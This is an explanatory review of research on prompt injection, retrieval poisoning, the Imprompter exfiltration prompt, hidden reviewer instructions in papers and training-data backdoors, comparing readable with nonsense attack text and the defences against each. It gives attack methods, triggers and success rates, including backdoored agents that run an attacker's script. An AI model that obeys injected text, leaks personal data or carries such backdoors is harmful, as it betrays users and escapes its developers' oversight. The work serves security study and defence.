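An earlier attack, *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024), used nonsense for only part of the injected text. It kept the command in plain language and surrounded it with optimised strings meant to make the model treat the command as an instruction instead of as material to summarise or translate. A person who found the text could therefore read what the attacker wanted, but might be puzzled by the strings around it.

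The attacker in this study knows neither the user's task nor how the application will present the text to the model, so Pasquini and colleagues ran the search over many combinations of tasks and commands, including summaries, translations, questions and coding. They then tested the strings on 100 new combinations. With 15 tokens before the command and 5 after it, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average across four open models. The best of 12 handwritten alternatives had at most half the attack's success rate on any model.

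The optimised strings did not look like known attacks or like each other. Two produced with the same settings shared only 5% of their tokens. But the strings had some features in common, including stray brackets, code comment symbols, and rough copies of the tags that separate instructions in a chatbot's input. Fragments like these stand out in ordinary prose, so a scanner could look for them. They would be harder to spot on a page that already contains code.

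Pasquini and colleagues also used these features to write new text by hand. It beat the older handwritten attacks on all five models they tried, and on GPT-4 it succeeded about five times as often. The gap between optimised and handwritten text therefore existed partly because the earlier handwritten attacks were weak. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest.

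### Getting a search service to pick the text

If a user sends an agent to a particular page, the planted text only has to be on that page. But agents often search a large collection of pages, emails or company documents first. In that case, planted text that no human sees still can't affect the model unless the search returns it.

Many search systems turn each request and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the request's. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, attacked this step. If *Q*(*q*) is the embedding of a request and *P*(*a*) that of a planted passage, the system scores their similarity by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, written *Q*(*q*)·*P*(*a*). The researchers looked for a passage with the highest average score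 over *n* sample requests:

average score = [*Q*(*q*₁)·*P*(*a*) + … + *Q*(*qₙ*)·*P*(*a*)] / *n*.

The search replaced words in an ordinary passage until it was mostly nonsense with a few relevant keywords. Zhong and colleagues added 1, 10 or 50 such passages to a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and tested it with questions that the search had not used. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results.

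| Search model | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever with further training | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that this method assumes access to a full training set of queries. This is less limiting than it sounds, because the passages for Contriever also worked on very different subjects, such as finance, where they reached the top 20 for 94% of questions. The attacker does need to know the search model, because the passages almost never transferred to another model and had no effect on keyword search.

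Most of these passages were designed only to be retrieved and carried no message. When Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed sentence of misinformation, a single passage reached the top 20 results for 11.7% of questions, compared with 84.2% without the sentence. Using ten passages raised this to 59.6%.

A defender can catch such passages without anyone reading them. GPT-2 could distinguish them from the Wikipedia passages almost perfectly by how improbable their wording was. Their embeddings were also unusually large. Limiting embedding size cut the success rate of 50 passages from 99.4% to 0.6%, but also lowered the search's normal accuracy from 56.7% to 53.4%. The attackers had not adapted to either defence.

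In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) split the injected text into a short optimised fragment to get it retrieved and a readable command to control the model. They planted one text at a time in 11 collections and tested 100 requests on each. The command alone never reached the top five results. With a fragment of about ten tokens in front, it reached the top five nearly every time in most collections.

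Nonsense text does this much better than a plain command. In one test, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and a single planted email made a group of agents using GPT-4o send out secret login keys more than 80% of the time.

But Chang and colleagues optimised each fragment for one known request. The attacker also needs access to the right embedding model, or a good guess at which one the target uses. Fragments made with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's, while those made with OpenAI's averaged a 74% success rate across the models tested.

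Readable text can get into the results as well. Pasquini and colleagues put their injected text inside a relevant paragraph, and at a common setting it reached the model about 80% of the time. The handwritten attacks reached it less often, mainly because they contained line breaks, where the software tends to split a document. An attacker could fix that without using gibberish. In a live test, Pasquini put a harmless command in an invisible part of a personal web page, next to a short description of the page's owner. When asked about Pasquini, the chatbot service HuggingChat found the page and followed the command.

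*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways to promote a page without gibberish. It used 300 requests on a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts, then added an automatic scanner that looked for signs of search manipulation and text that resembled instructions. The table shows how often the planted page reached the top ten in a keyword search.

| How the page attracted the search | No scanner | With scanner |
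|---|---|---|
| Repeated key terms in the title and opening | 100% | 8.3% |
| Opened with a summary written for the request | 100% | 23.0% |
| Copied most of a relevant abstract | 76.3% | 19.7% |
| Put the request's terms in hidden metadata | 100% | 12.3% |

The scanner read the metadata, so it could detect terms hidden from visitors. It wrongly removed about 0.6% of harmless results. These attackers had not adapted to it either, and it was developed with access to all four designs, so a new design might evade it more often.

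Nonsense therefore has its clearest advantage when a service searches by embeddings. Chang and colleagues found that repeating the user's request in front of the command was much less reliable than nonsense, and worked only about 20% of the time on one collection. On a keyword search, filling a page with the right words is easier and works better than the nonsense Zhong and colleagues tried.

A model does not necessarily follow a planted instruction that appears in its search results. In a small follow-up, Zhou and colleagues gave two small models 104 sets of results containing such an instruction. They could not confirm that either model followed it for any of the sets, even without the scanner.

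### What a confirmation prompt shows

The user may have a last chance to stop an attack when the agent asks for permission to act. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 deployed agents and found that 15 asked for approval during a task. What the user sees varies a lot.

| What the prompt shows | Examples |
|---|---|
| A bare question about whether to allow the action | ChatGPT Actions, Manus |
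| The exact command | Claude Code |
| The command and why it might be risky | Gemini CLI, when it asks for wider access |
| The proposed changes to a file | Claude Code, Devin |
| A plan of the work | Devin |
| A summary that the user can expand | GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

None of these categories consists of the page or email that led the agent to propose the action. An expandable summary could include it, but Wang and colleagues don't describe one that does. The wording of the injected text therefore makes little difference at this stage. The attacker needs an action that seems to fit the task, such as opening a seller's website while the user is shopping for a kettle. The user may then approve it whether the agent was following plain English or a string of brackets and word fragments.

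Many users don't look closely at the action either. Wang and colleagues say that one programming task can trigger dozens of approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions went through without a prompt, in some cases because users turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For instance, a short command to run a program can look routine even when the program is harmful.

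Agents take some actions without asking the user for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and four asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time. The exception, ChatGPT's agent mode, operates a remote browser and gave them no way to set permissions for it. OpenAI's separate check on information leaving a conversation could still interrupt a data theft, but it is less likely to stop the agent from clicking an advertisement or closing a tab, the kinds of actions that Johnson and colleagues' strings produced.

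Developers could show users more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an expandable panel that gives the reason for the agent's proposed action, and a separate list of the documents it retrieved and their sources. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) focuses on the action and proposes that the prompt restate what the user wanted and state the combined effect of the agent's steps.

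Showing users the source text would reveal a hidden English command and the attacker's goal to anyone who read it. A nonsense string would look strange, but readers couldn't tell what it was meant to do. A confirmation prompt that states the consequence of the agent's action would help with both, because the user could reject a transfer of private files without understanding why the agent had proposed it.

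## Text that people review: noticing is not understanding

Users who see a confirmation prompt judge an action, but moderators, editors, shoppers and programmers often judge the text itself. Whether they stop an attack depends on whether they see the attacker's text, find it odd, and can tell what it does. The table gives the likely answers to these three questions for four kinds of text.

| Text | Do readers see it? | Does it seem odd? | Can they tell what it does? |
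|---|---|---|---|
| A plain instruction in white letters on a white page | No | Yes, once revealed | Yes, once revealed |
| An instruction written as a routine step | Yes | Often not | Only if they think through the consequences |
| A review with words swapped to fool a filter | Yes | Often | They can usually follow the review, but not see why the filter fails |
| Optimised nonsense | Yes, unless it is hidden | Almost always | Rarely |

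### How often people spot altered reviews

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people using more than 3,000 short reviews of films and businesses. Many of the reviews came from nine attacks that swap words until a classifier misjudges whether a review is favourable. Participants thought a computer had altered 60% of the attacked reviews and 21% of the real ones. The rate for individual attacks ranged from 47% to 69%.

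Morris and colleagues had proposed a formal version of this test, in which a text counts as non-suspicious if the share of judges who think a computer altered it is no higher than a threshold the researcher picks. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that attackers should aim for 21%, the rate for real reviews, but none of the nine attacks came close to it.

But a moderator would struggle to use such judgements. Suppose attackers have altered 100 of 10,000 reviews. At the rates in the survey, a moderator would flag about 60 of the altered reviews, along with more than 2,100 unaltered ones. The participants also had an easier job than a moderator, because half the reviews they saw in this part of the survey came from attacks and they were asked about every review.

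Suspicion depended heavily on how clear the meaning seemed. The table covers only the altered reviews.

| How clear participants found the meaning | Share they thought a computer had altered |
|---|---|
| Not clear | 86.8% |
| Barely clear | 75.7% |
| Almost clear | 56.7% |
| Very clear | 25.5% |

An altered review with a very clear meaning therefore aroused little more suspicion than a real one.

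Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors (44.6%) than of texts in which they saw none (73.0%). This is surprising, and the labels may be swapped. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that the person saw no errors. If 44.6% is the figure for "yes" and 73.0% is the figure for "no", people were more suspicious of texts with bad grammar.

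### Which changes seem worst

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, studied three kinds of change that they thought readers would find especially odd: altering a name (an attack turned "china", the country, into "porcelain"), using the wrong form of a word ("technician" for "technical"), and inserting a foreign word. Judges compared 1,800 customer reviews with versions altered by the same word-swapping attack, rating each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different).

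| Kind of change | Reviews | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,800 | 2.82 |
| Altered name | 100 | 3.12 |
| Wrong word form | 598 | 2.84 |
| Foreign word | 22 | 2.78 |

Only altered names had a statistically significant effect. Twenty-two reviews are too few to tell whether people notice foreign words. All three kinds of change together explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings.

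The judges also saw the original next to the altered version, with the changed words in colour, so their ratings measure how much the altered text differed from the original. A moderator sees only the altered text. A review about importing cables from "the us and porcelain" would probably puzzle a moderator too, but replacing one plausible company name with another might not.

Tonni and colleagues then added rules against all three kinds of change and reran the attack on the 449 reviews with the worst ratings. Ratings improved for 247 of them. Some of this improvement might have happened without the rules, because most of the original ratings came from a single judge, and a second judge would sometimes have given the same text a better rating.

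### From altered sentences to nonsense

Neither study used optimised nonsense. The closest comparison is the reviews whose meaning was not clear at all, and people flagged 87% of those. Those reviews still used ordinary words in roughly ordinary sentences, so a string of brackets and word fragments in a hotel review should stand out at least as much.

Elsewhere, a reader who notices the string may take it for a formatting fault, an option that Dyrmishi and colleagues' questionnaire did not offer.

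The comparison is less useful for understanding, because an optimised string has no message to follow. People could usually still tell whether a review with swapped words was favourable, judging correctly 72% of the time, compared with 89% for real reviews. Readers are therefore more likely to notice an optimised string than a swapped word, but less likely to understand it.

### Noticing a problem without identifying it

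Readable text can also have a hidden purpose. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in README files, which explain how to install and use software. The instructions were for an AI agent to send private files to an attacker, and were sometimes disguised as a sensible backup or a company policy. A commercial agent that followed the files leaked data up to 85% of the time.

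The researchers then asked 15 people from a European university to review three files each and mark any sentence that needed clarifying, rewriting or removing. Nobody identified the planted instruction. In 24 of the 45 reviews, participants commented on nothing abnormal. In 18, they complained only about grammar or unnatural phrasing, and not necessarily in the planted sentence. In the other three, they vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate.

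Kao and colleagues deliberately did not mention security, so the result applies to ordinary reading, not to a security check. The group was also small. Even if one reader in ten could identify such text, the chance that all 15 would miss it is about one in five.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured noticing and understanding more directly, in a larger experiment where 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had manipulated. Among those who got only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something unusual and 2.7% could correctly describe the attack.

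These users were judging the agent's work, not the text that had misled it, but in one task the work itself showed a visible sign of manipulation. White text in a job advertisement had instructed the agent to use the German spelling of "university" in English cover letters. With only the general warning, 6.3% of users noticed anything unusual, compared with 40% when an alert interrupted them if the output looked suspicious. One misspelt word is much easier to miss than a line of nonsense, but the result suggests that people absorbed in a task can overlook things they would notice if told to check.

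### Imprompter: a prompt that hides its purpose

Attackers gained nothing from using unreadable text in these experiments. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which it might help them. A job applicant visits a prompt marketplace, a website where people share or sell instructions for chatbots, to find a prompt that improves cover letters. An attacker has posted a string of nonsense there and claimed that it improves them. The applicant pastes the string into a chat that contains their letter.

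The string makes the chatbot pick out the applicant's personal details and write them into the web address of an image. The applicant's browser contacts that address to load the image, and in doing so sends the details to the attacker's server. The image is a single transparent pixel, so the applicant sees what looks like an empty reply and tries a different prompt.

An attacker who wrote the prompt in plain English would have to ask for names, contact details and card numbers and tell the chatbot to add them to a web address, so anyone who read it would have good reason not to run it.

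Fu and colleagues used open models to find suitable strings, then tried them on two commercial chatbots, Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese service ChatGLM. They used 25 conversations about job, visa and similar applications. The table compares the nonsense strings with a plain-English instruction to do the same thing. The last two columns cover only the conversations in which the chatbot produced a working image link.

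| Chatbot and prompt | Produced a working link | Share of extracted items that were personal data | Share of the personal data extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, nonsense | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| LeChat, plain English | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM, nonsense | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM, plain English | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate of nearly 80% on LeChat. That matches the attack's precision (the share of extracted items that were personal data) on the open Mistral model, which was 79.8%. Precision on LeChat itself was 70.4%. Both precision figures somewhat understate the attack's success, because useful background, such as someone applying for a visa, counts as a mistake.

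Multiplying the first and last columns gives the share of personal data that an attacker could expect to collect from all the conversations. This is about 41% with nonsense and 21% with plain English on LeChat, and 58% and 19% on ChatGLM. The nonsense was more effective as well as harder to read, but the comparison favours it because the researchers used many hours of computing to produce the strings and wrote the English instruction by hand. A second nonsense prompt on ChatGLM nearly always produced a link but never extracted any personal data.

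According to *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* (Willison, 2024), Mistral has since fixed the weakness by restricting images in LeChat's replies. The fix works even if nobody recognises the prompt as malicious, and it also blocks this route for the plain-English version.

### Whether people would run a prompt they cannot read

The attack works on the applicant only if they run the prompt. In Willison's summary, people could be tricked more easily into pasting a prompt if its purpose isn't clear. That is plausible when the alternative is a prompt that openly asks for their card number. But an attacker has other options, and Fu and colleagues did not test the idea on people. They measured unreadability by perplexity, which was about 7,500 for the LeChat string and 110 for the English instruction. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a person can guess what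 the string is for or would be willing to run it.

A careful person might guess quite a lot about the LeChat string's purpose, because it contains the attacker's web address and English words such as "information" and "conversation". Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the string partly reveals its purpose to a reader who knows what to look for. Even a reader who doesn't know could ask why a prompt for polishing a letter needs a web address.

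There is some reason to think people would run it anyway. In the Anthropic exercise described earlier, an attacker stole an employee's credentials by persuading them to paste in a ready-made prompt. Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also share the string on social media and dare people to see what it does to ChatGPT. Its strangeness would be part of the appeal for curious people. Researchers have also found that automatically tuning prompts for harmless purposes sometimes produces unreadable ones. If people came to expect good prompts to look strange, the applicant would have less reason to be suspicious.

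However, an attacker who wants people to run a prompt could write a long, helpful-looking one and put a harmful step in the middle, disguised like the instructions in the README files. Presumably, this would put off fewer people than nonsense would. An experiment could offer people several prompts with the same description and ratings, including one that is unreadable and one with a disguised step, and record which they run. The unreadable prompt would serve an attacker better only if it collected enough extra data from each user to make up for having fewer users.

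### Rejecting whatever nobody can understand

A reviewer can reject a string without understanding it. A prompt marketplace could reject any prompt whose purpose its staff can't work out, and a moderator could delete any review that contains a meaningless passage. Under such a rule, a readable instruction disguised as routine advice is more likely to get through than gibberish.

The rule does little harm where all text should be readable prose in a language the reviewer knows. A hotel loses almost nothing by removing reviews full of stray brackets. But a reviewer who judges reviews by whether they seem odd will still make mistakes, as the participants did with a fifth of the real reviews. Some of those mistakes would probably affect people writing in a second language.

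Nonsense is harder to spot in software, because programs and their documentation contain commands, file paths, access keys and long strings of characters not meant for people to read. Kao and colleagues tried several ready-made scanners on README files with and without planted instructions. A scanner for computer code flagged 90% of the harmful files but also 90% of the harmless ones. A scanner for personal details, such as names and email addresses, flagged all the harmful files and 90% of the harmless ones. Neither scanner looks for nonsense, but the results show how much ordinary documentation a crude rule can block.

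Asking a language model whether each file was safe worked better on harmless files. GPT-4o flagged none of them and caught 90% of the files with a planted instruction, but only 30% when the instruction was on a page that the file linked to. These instructions were readable, so the model could judge their content. It might have had less meaningful content to judge if they had been optimised nonsense.

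A reviewer can also ask what an unreadable string is for. If a programmer says it is a checksum, a code that reveals whether a file has changed, the reviewer can check by recalculating it. Reviewers can do this for a few strings in a small project, but not for a million product codes in a spreadsheet. People who check training data have the same problem on a much larger scale.

A reviewer who reads only English can't tell at a glance whether text in an unfamiliar script is a sentence or a jumble. Translating the text should usually settle this, since an ordinary Finnish paragraph becomes an ordinary English one. Translation is less reliable for short texts, slang and text that mixes languages. Banning mixed languages would catch the strings Fu and colleagues found, which combine fragments from several scripts, but it would also block many ordinary messages.

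If the text is a prompt or a program, the reviewer can also run it in an isolated environment with invented personal data. If a prompt for polishing letters tries to send that data to an outside server, the reviewer learns what the prompt does even if they can't read it. An attacker could get around this test with a string that works only in certain conversations, so a harmless test run doesn't prove that a prompt is safe.

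### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

In peer review, researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Some reviewers now give the paper to a language model, so both a person and a model may read it. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that authors were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share their work. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 such papers. Some of the instructions were just orders to give a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the assessment.

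A visible sentence demanding praise would get an author into trouble even if it were fluent, so authors hid the instructions instead of trying to make them look like part of the paper. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested this kind of attack with invisible white text. In one version, the attacker has a stand-in AI reviewer score the paper, rewrites the instruction in response, and repeats this until the paper gets the top rating of 10. But hiding the text doesn't guarantee success. *Publish to Perish* (2025), whose main experiments used 26 papers and several commercial models, reports that some of its attacks were not very effective.

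Optimised nonsense could be hidden in the same white text. Its main advantage might be that, if someone found it, the author could more easily pass it off as a file-conversion error. A hidden sentence that demands a positive review shows what the author wanted. Some people have defended such sentences as traps for reviewers who use AI without permission, but *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects this excuse because the instructions consistently favoured the author. Being able to deny intent matters more to authors, whose names are on their papers, than to an anonymous attacker.

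Authors are also protected because they can remove the instruction after it has taken effect and before the paper is published. When a paper arrives, a journal could check for both kinds of hidden text by comparing the text that software extracts from the file with the text visible on the page. Anything that appears only in the extracted version needs an explanation, whether or not people can read it.

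### Product listings

A seller who wants an AI shopping assistant to recommend a product may not be able to hide text that way, and the listing still has to persuade shoppers. Nonsense in the description could make the product look like a scam or lead the marketplace to remove it.

The seller might accept losing some trust in return for more recommendations. Suppose an assistant recommends a kettle to 100 of every 1,000 shoppers who ask for one, and 10% of those 100 buy it, which makes ten sales. If a nonsense string raises recommendations to 300 but puts off half of the shoppers who would otherwise have bought the kettle, the seller makes 15 sales. The string would reduce sales only if it put off more than two-thirds of those shoppers.

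How many buyers the string puts off depends on what they see. Shoppers who open the listing may notice it, but product pages are already full of model numbers and lists of compatible parts, and a short string might pass for one of these. If shoppers let the assistant place the order, they may never see the listing.

Li and colleagues tested a similar situation with readable text. Their agent compared ride services, and the description of one service told it to add $10 to a competitor's price. Users saw the comparison but not the description. With a general warning at the start, 7.9% of users noticed anything unusual, and an interrupting alert raised this only to 15%. They would have had to look up the competitor's fare themselves to discover the false price.

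## Poisoned training data: which parts must look natural

Poisoned training data affects the model that a developer later trains on it, unlike a hidden instruction in a paper or product listing, which works on whatever model reads it. The harm from poisoned data may occur in a chat that the attacker never sees.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection, most of it copied from the web, where almost anyone can publish. In fine-tuning, it then learns how to behave from a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. An attacker can try to plant text in either dataset.

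Attackers who poison training data usually want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, an attacker might publish hundreds of pages in which a made-up code word always comes just before praise for one brand of kettle. A model trained on those pages might later praise that brand whenever a request contains the code word.

The planted pages have to get past whoever selects the training data, the code word has to reach the trained model, and the praise has to persuade a shopper. Gibberish could therefore ruin the attack in one of these parts but not in another.

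### Triggers that the attacker types

An attacker who will type the trigger can choose any string, and a rare one has advantages. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) point out in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that a common word such as "the" would keep setting off the backdoor in unrelated text, so someone would notice. Later fine-tuning would also tend to overwrite what the model had learned about a common word.

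"Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models" used five two-letter fragments as triggers. The attacker publishes a model with altered weights for others to download and fine-tune, rather than planting documents. With the paper's two new methods, inserting a fragment made a film-review classifier label at least 99.8% of unfavourable sentences as favourable. A spammer could use the same method against a spam filter, and two stray letters would hardly bother the recipient.

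Researchers still use rare triggers. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) used an uncommon symbol repeated ten times as a trigger. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately planted harmless three-word Latin triggers in a set of open English and French models, for researchers to practise detecting. These triggers switch the output to another language. Rare strings are convenient in experiments because they almost never occur by chance, so their popularity in papers is weak evidence about what attackers would choose.

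An attacker can also put a rare trigger on a web page for a model to read. Anthropic suggests someone might do this to make models unusable whenever they retrieve content from a particular site. The trigger would be exposed to the same readers and scanners as an indirect prompt injection, and the attacker could hide it from visitors in the same ways.

### Triggers that ordinary users type

Sometimes the attacker wants other people to set off the backdoor without knowing it. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that continues whatever its user has written. The attacker doesn't control that input, so the trigger has to be something the user would write anyway.

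When the trigger is an ordinary word, normal text can set off the backdoor by accident. Zhang and colleagues therefore required two chosen words to appear together. Training the model on examples that contained both words was not enough, because either word alone often set off the backdoor, so they added harmless examples that contained only one of the words.

They also put the trigger words in complete sentences, to match what users write and to get past simple checks such as grammar software. The sentences were only roughly fluent. One describes an eclipse as a time when "a massive of frozen light falls over the forest". A current language model could easily write more fluent ones.

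In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), the trigger was the title of a James Bond film. If a company used the poisoned classifier to measure public opinion, it would count many unfavourable posts about the film as favourable. The people posting would supply the trigger by naming the film.

### Triggers that the victim's computer supplies

With agents, a trigger may already be on the victim's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models from scratch on poisoned web text, then turned each into an agent that runs commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that script at any time.

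One trigger was a rare form of the East Asian full stop, repeated ten times, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name Anthropic, which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The table shows the share of prompts for which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

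| Size of model | Rare string | File path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The ordinary-looking trigger worked far better, and the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's machine to use it. It also worked with file paths that had not appeared in the planted documents. Hu and colleagues measure success over 32 attempts because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times, but the chance of success on any single request is lower.

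The experiment doesn't show that the file path worked better because it looked natural. The path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in background text, such as a log or a chat message, attached to an ordinary task. Moving the string out of that text and into a random position made little difference (12.5% instead of 10.5%). But a planted document could present the malicious command as a routine installation step for software at that path, which would give the model a plausible reason to run it that a row of full stops doesn't provide.

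### Whether detection depends on oddness

An early defence called ONION looks for words that don't fit their surroundings. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, measure the perplexity of a whole sentence, *p*₀, then remove one word at a time and measure it again. If *pᵢ* is the perplexity without word *i*, that word's suspicion score is

*fᵢ* = *p*₀ − *pᵢ*.

Suppose a sentence has a perplexity of 900. If removing a stray two-letter fragment lowers it to 150, the fragment scores 750. If removing an ordinary word lowers it only to 880, that word scores 20. Before the sentence reaches the model, ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold.

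Qi and colleagues tested several kinds of trigger. The table gives attack success rates against a BERT classifier on single sentences from film reviews. The rates after ONION are calculated from the reductions they report.

| Trigger | Without ONION | With ONION |
|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 100% | 38% |
| A moderately common word | 100% | 33% |
| A very common word | 93% | 39% |
| A complete sentence | 100% | 76% |

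Using common words didn't protect the attack, because it inserted them at random, where they didn't fit. A complete sentence survived much better here, probably because each of its words fits the words next to it. But on a news classifier, ONION cut the sentence attack's success rate to 37%, compared with 52% for an attack that inserted five rare words. Odd words can be harder to remove when there are several of them. *BadPre* (2021) found that ONION reliably removed a single trigger word, but usually left one behind when two stood side by side.

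ONION also removed an average of 0.63 words, mostly rare ones, from each harmless film-review sentence. This lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about one percentage point, but deleting an unusual word could matter much more in a command or a legal document. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) warn in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that looking for anomalies may cause false positives because real data contains many anomalies. ONION is also poorly suited to catching a trigger like Hu and colleagues' file path, which fits naturally in the request that contains it.

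### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents mattered instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more data, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and variations in the amount of data.

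Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, a computer command in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested.

For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have to plant about 600 times as much. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches from English to German. The documents planted for that backdoor were readable apart from three Latin-style words, so a small number of documents can be enough even when they aren't gibberish.

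The random tokens also differ from an optimised string, because the attacker includes them to teach the model to output gibberish. An attacker with another aim would plant something else.

Souly and colleagues did not test data filtering and leave it to future work. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into the training data, not by the exact number of documents. It considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the planted text before the defender inspects the data and the model.

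Later training may also remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English, 100 examples cut the success rate of its language-switching backdoor to below 30%. That training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor may not be able to target it this way. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived three stages of ordinary later training in the largest model, with a success rate above 90% after each.

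### What filters do to planted comments

A person reading 250 words a minute would need well over 1,000 years to read 260 billion tokens, so programs do most of the checking of pretraining data. They remove duplicates, pages in the wrong language and pages that look poorly written.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether text planted in the comments under web pages would survive this process. They replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with short readable questions and answers, then ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training collection. They estimated the probability that an attempt succeeds as

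3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%.

Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction software kept 71.9% of planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed every filter. At these rates, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. The true number may be higher, because the 3.4% includes pages that require an account to comment. In a related count, fewer than a quarter of pages with comments had an open comment form.

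The filters removed nearly 95% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed about 93% of the same pages with their original comments. The filters assess whole pages, so they mostly rejected these pages for their other content. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Rewording the comments with an AI model over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, didn't significantly improve survival either.

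This suggests that a short string of nonsense on an otherwise good page might pass too, although Graf and colleagues ran this test only with readable comments. A document made up mostly of nonsense should be easier to catch. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted a backdoor using optimised texts that were not designed to look natural, and a ready-made quality classifier rated all of them low quality.

*Winter Soldier* adds that a perplexity filter could remove its poisoned texts, but it reports their average perplexity as 8.6, which would normally indicate very predictable writing. The figure may be logarithmic, which would make the ordinary perplexity about 5,400.

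### What rewriting removes

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The table shows how often each planted element survived the paraphrasing.

| Planted element | Survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters following a trigger | 1.2% |
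| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A meaningless trigger in a harmful question | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer to that question | 70.0% |
| A fluent claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

This is the clearest evidence that a planted document benefits from looking natural. If random characters passed the earlier filters as often as readable comments did, an attacker would need about 16 million pages for 250 documents to survive rewriting, compared with about 190,000 without rewriting.

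Rewriting can also break a backdoor by removing only the trigger, as the harmful question and answer show. The answer usually remains, but without the string that was supposed to trigger it. A trigger made of ordinary words might survive more often, since there is less reason to drop a film title or a product name when paraphrasing, but Graf and colleagues did not test one. Rewriting protects developers only if they don't also train on the original pages.

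Graf and colleagues also suggest defences that don't depend on how the text reads. A developer could discard comments before training or give less weight to pages where anyone can post.

### Ordinary prose and imitation chats

A planted document can be readable and still stand out because of its format. Earlier attacks often imitated a conversation between a user and an assistant, with labels for each speaker, and a filter can search for those labels.

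Hu and colleagues compared such transcripts with ordinary technical prose, such as a forum answer or a note about a software update, that stated which command the trigger called for. The prose worked at least as well as the transcripts for every trigger and model size, and usually much better. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model a fact about what a situation requires, which later training doesn't correct, whereas a transcript teaches only a pattern of response. But neither kind of document had to pass a filter, because they added both to an already filtered collection.

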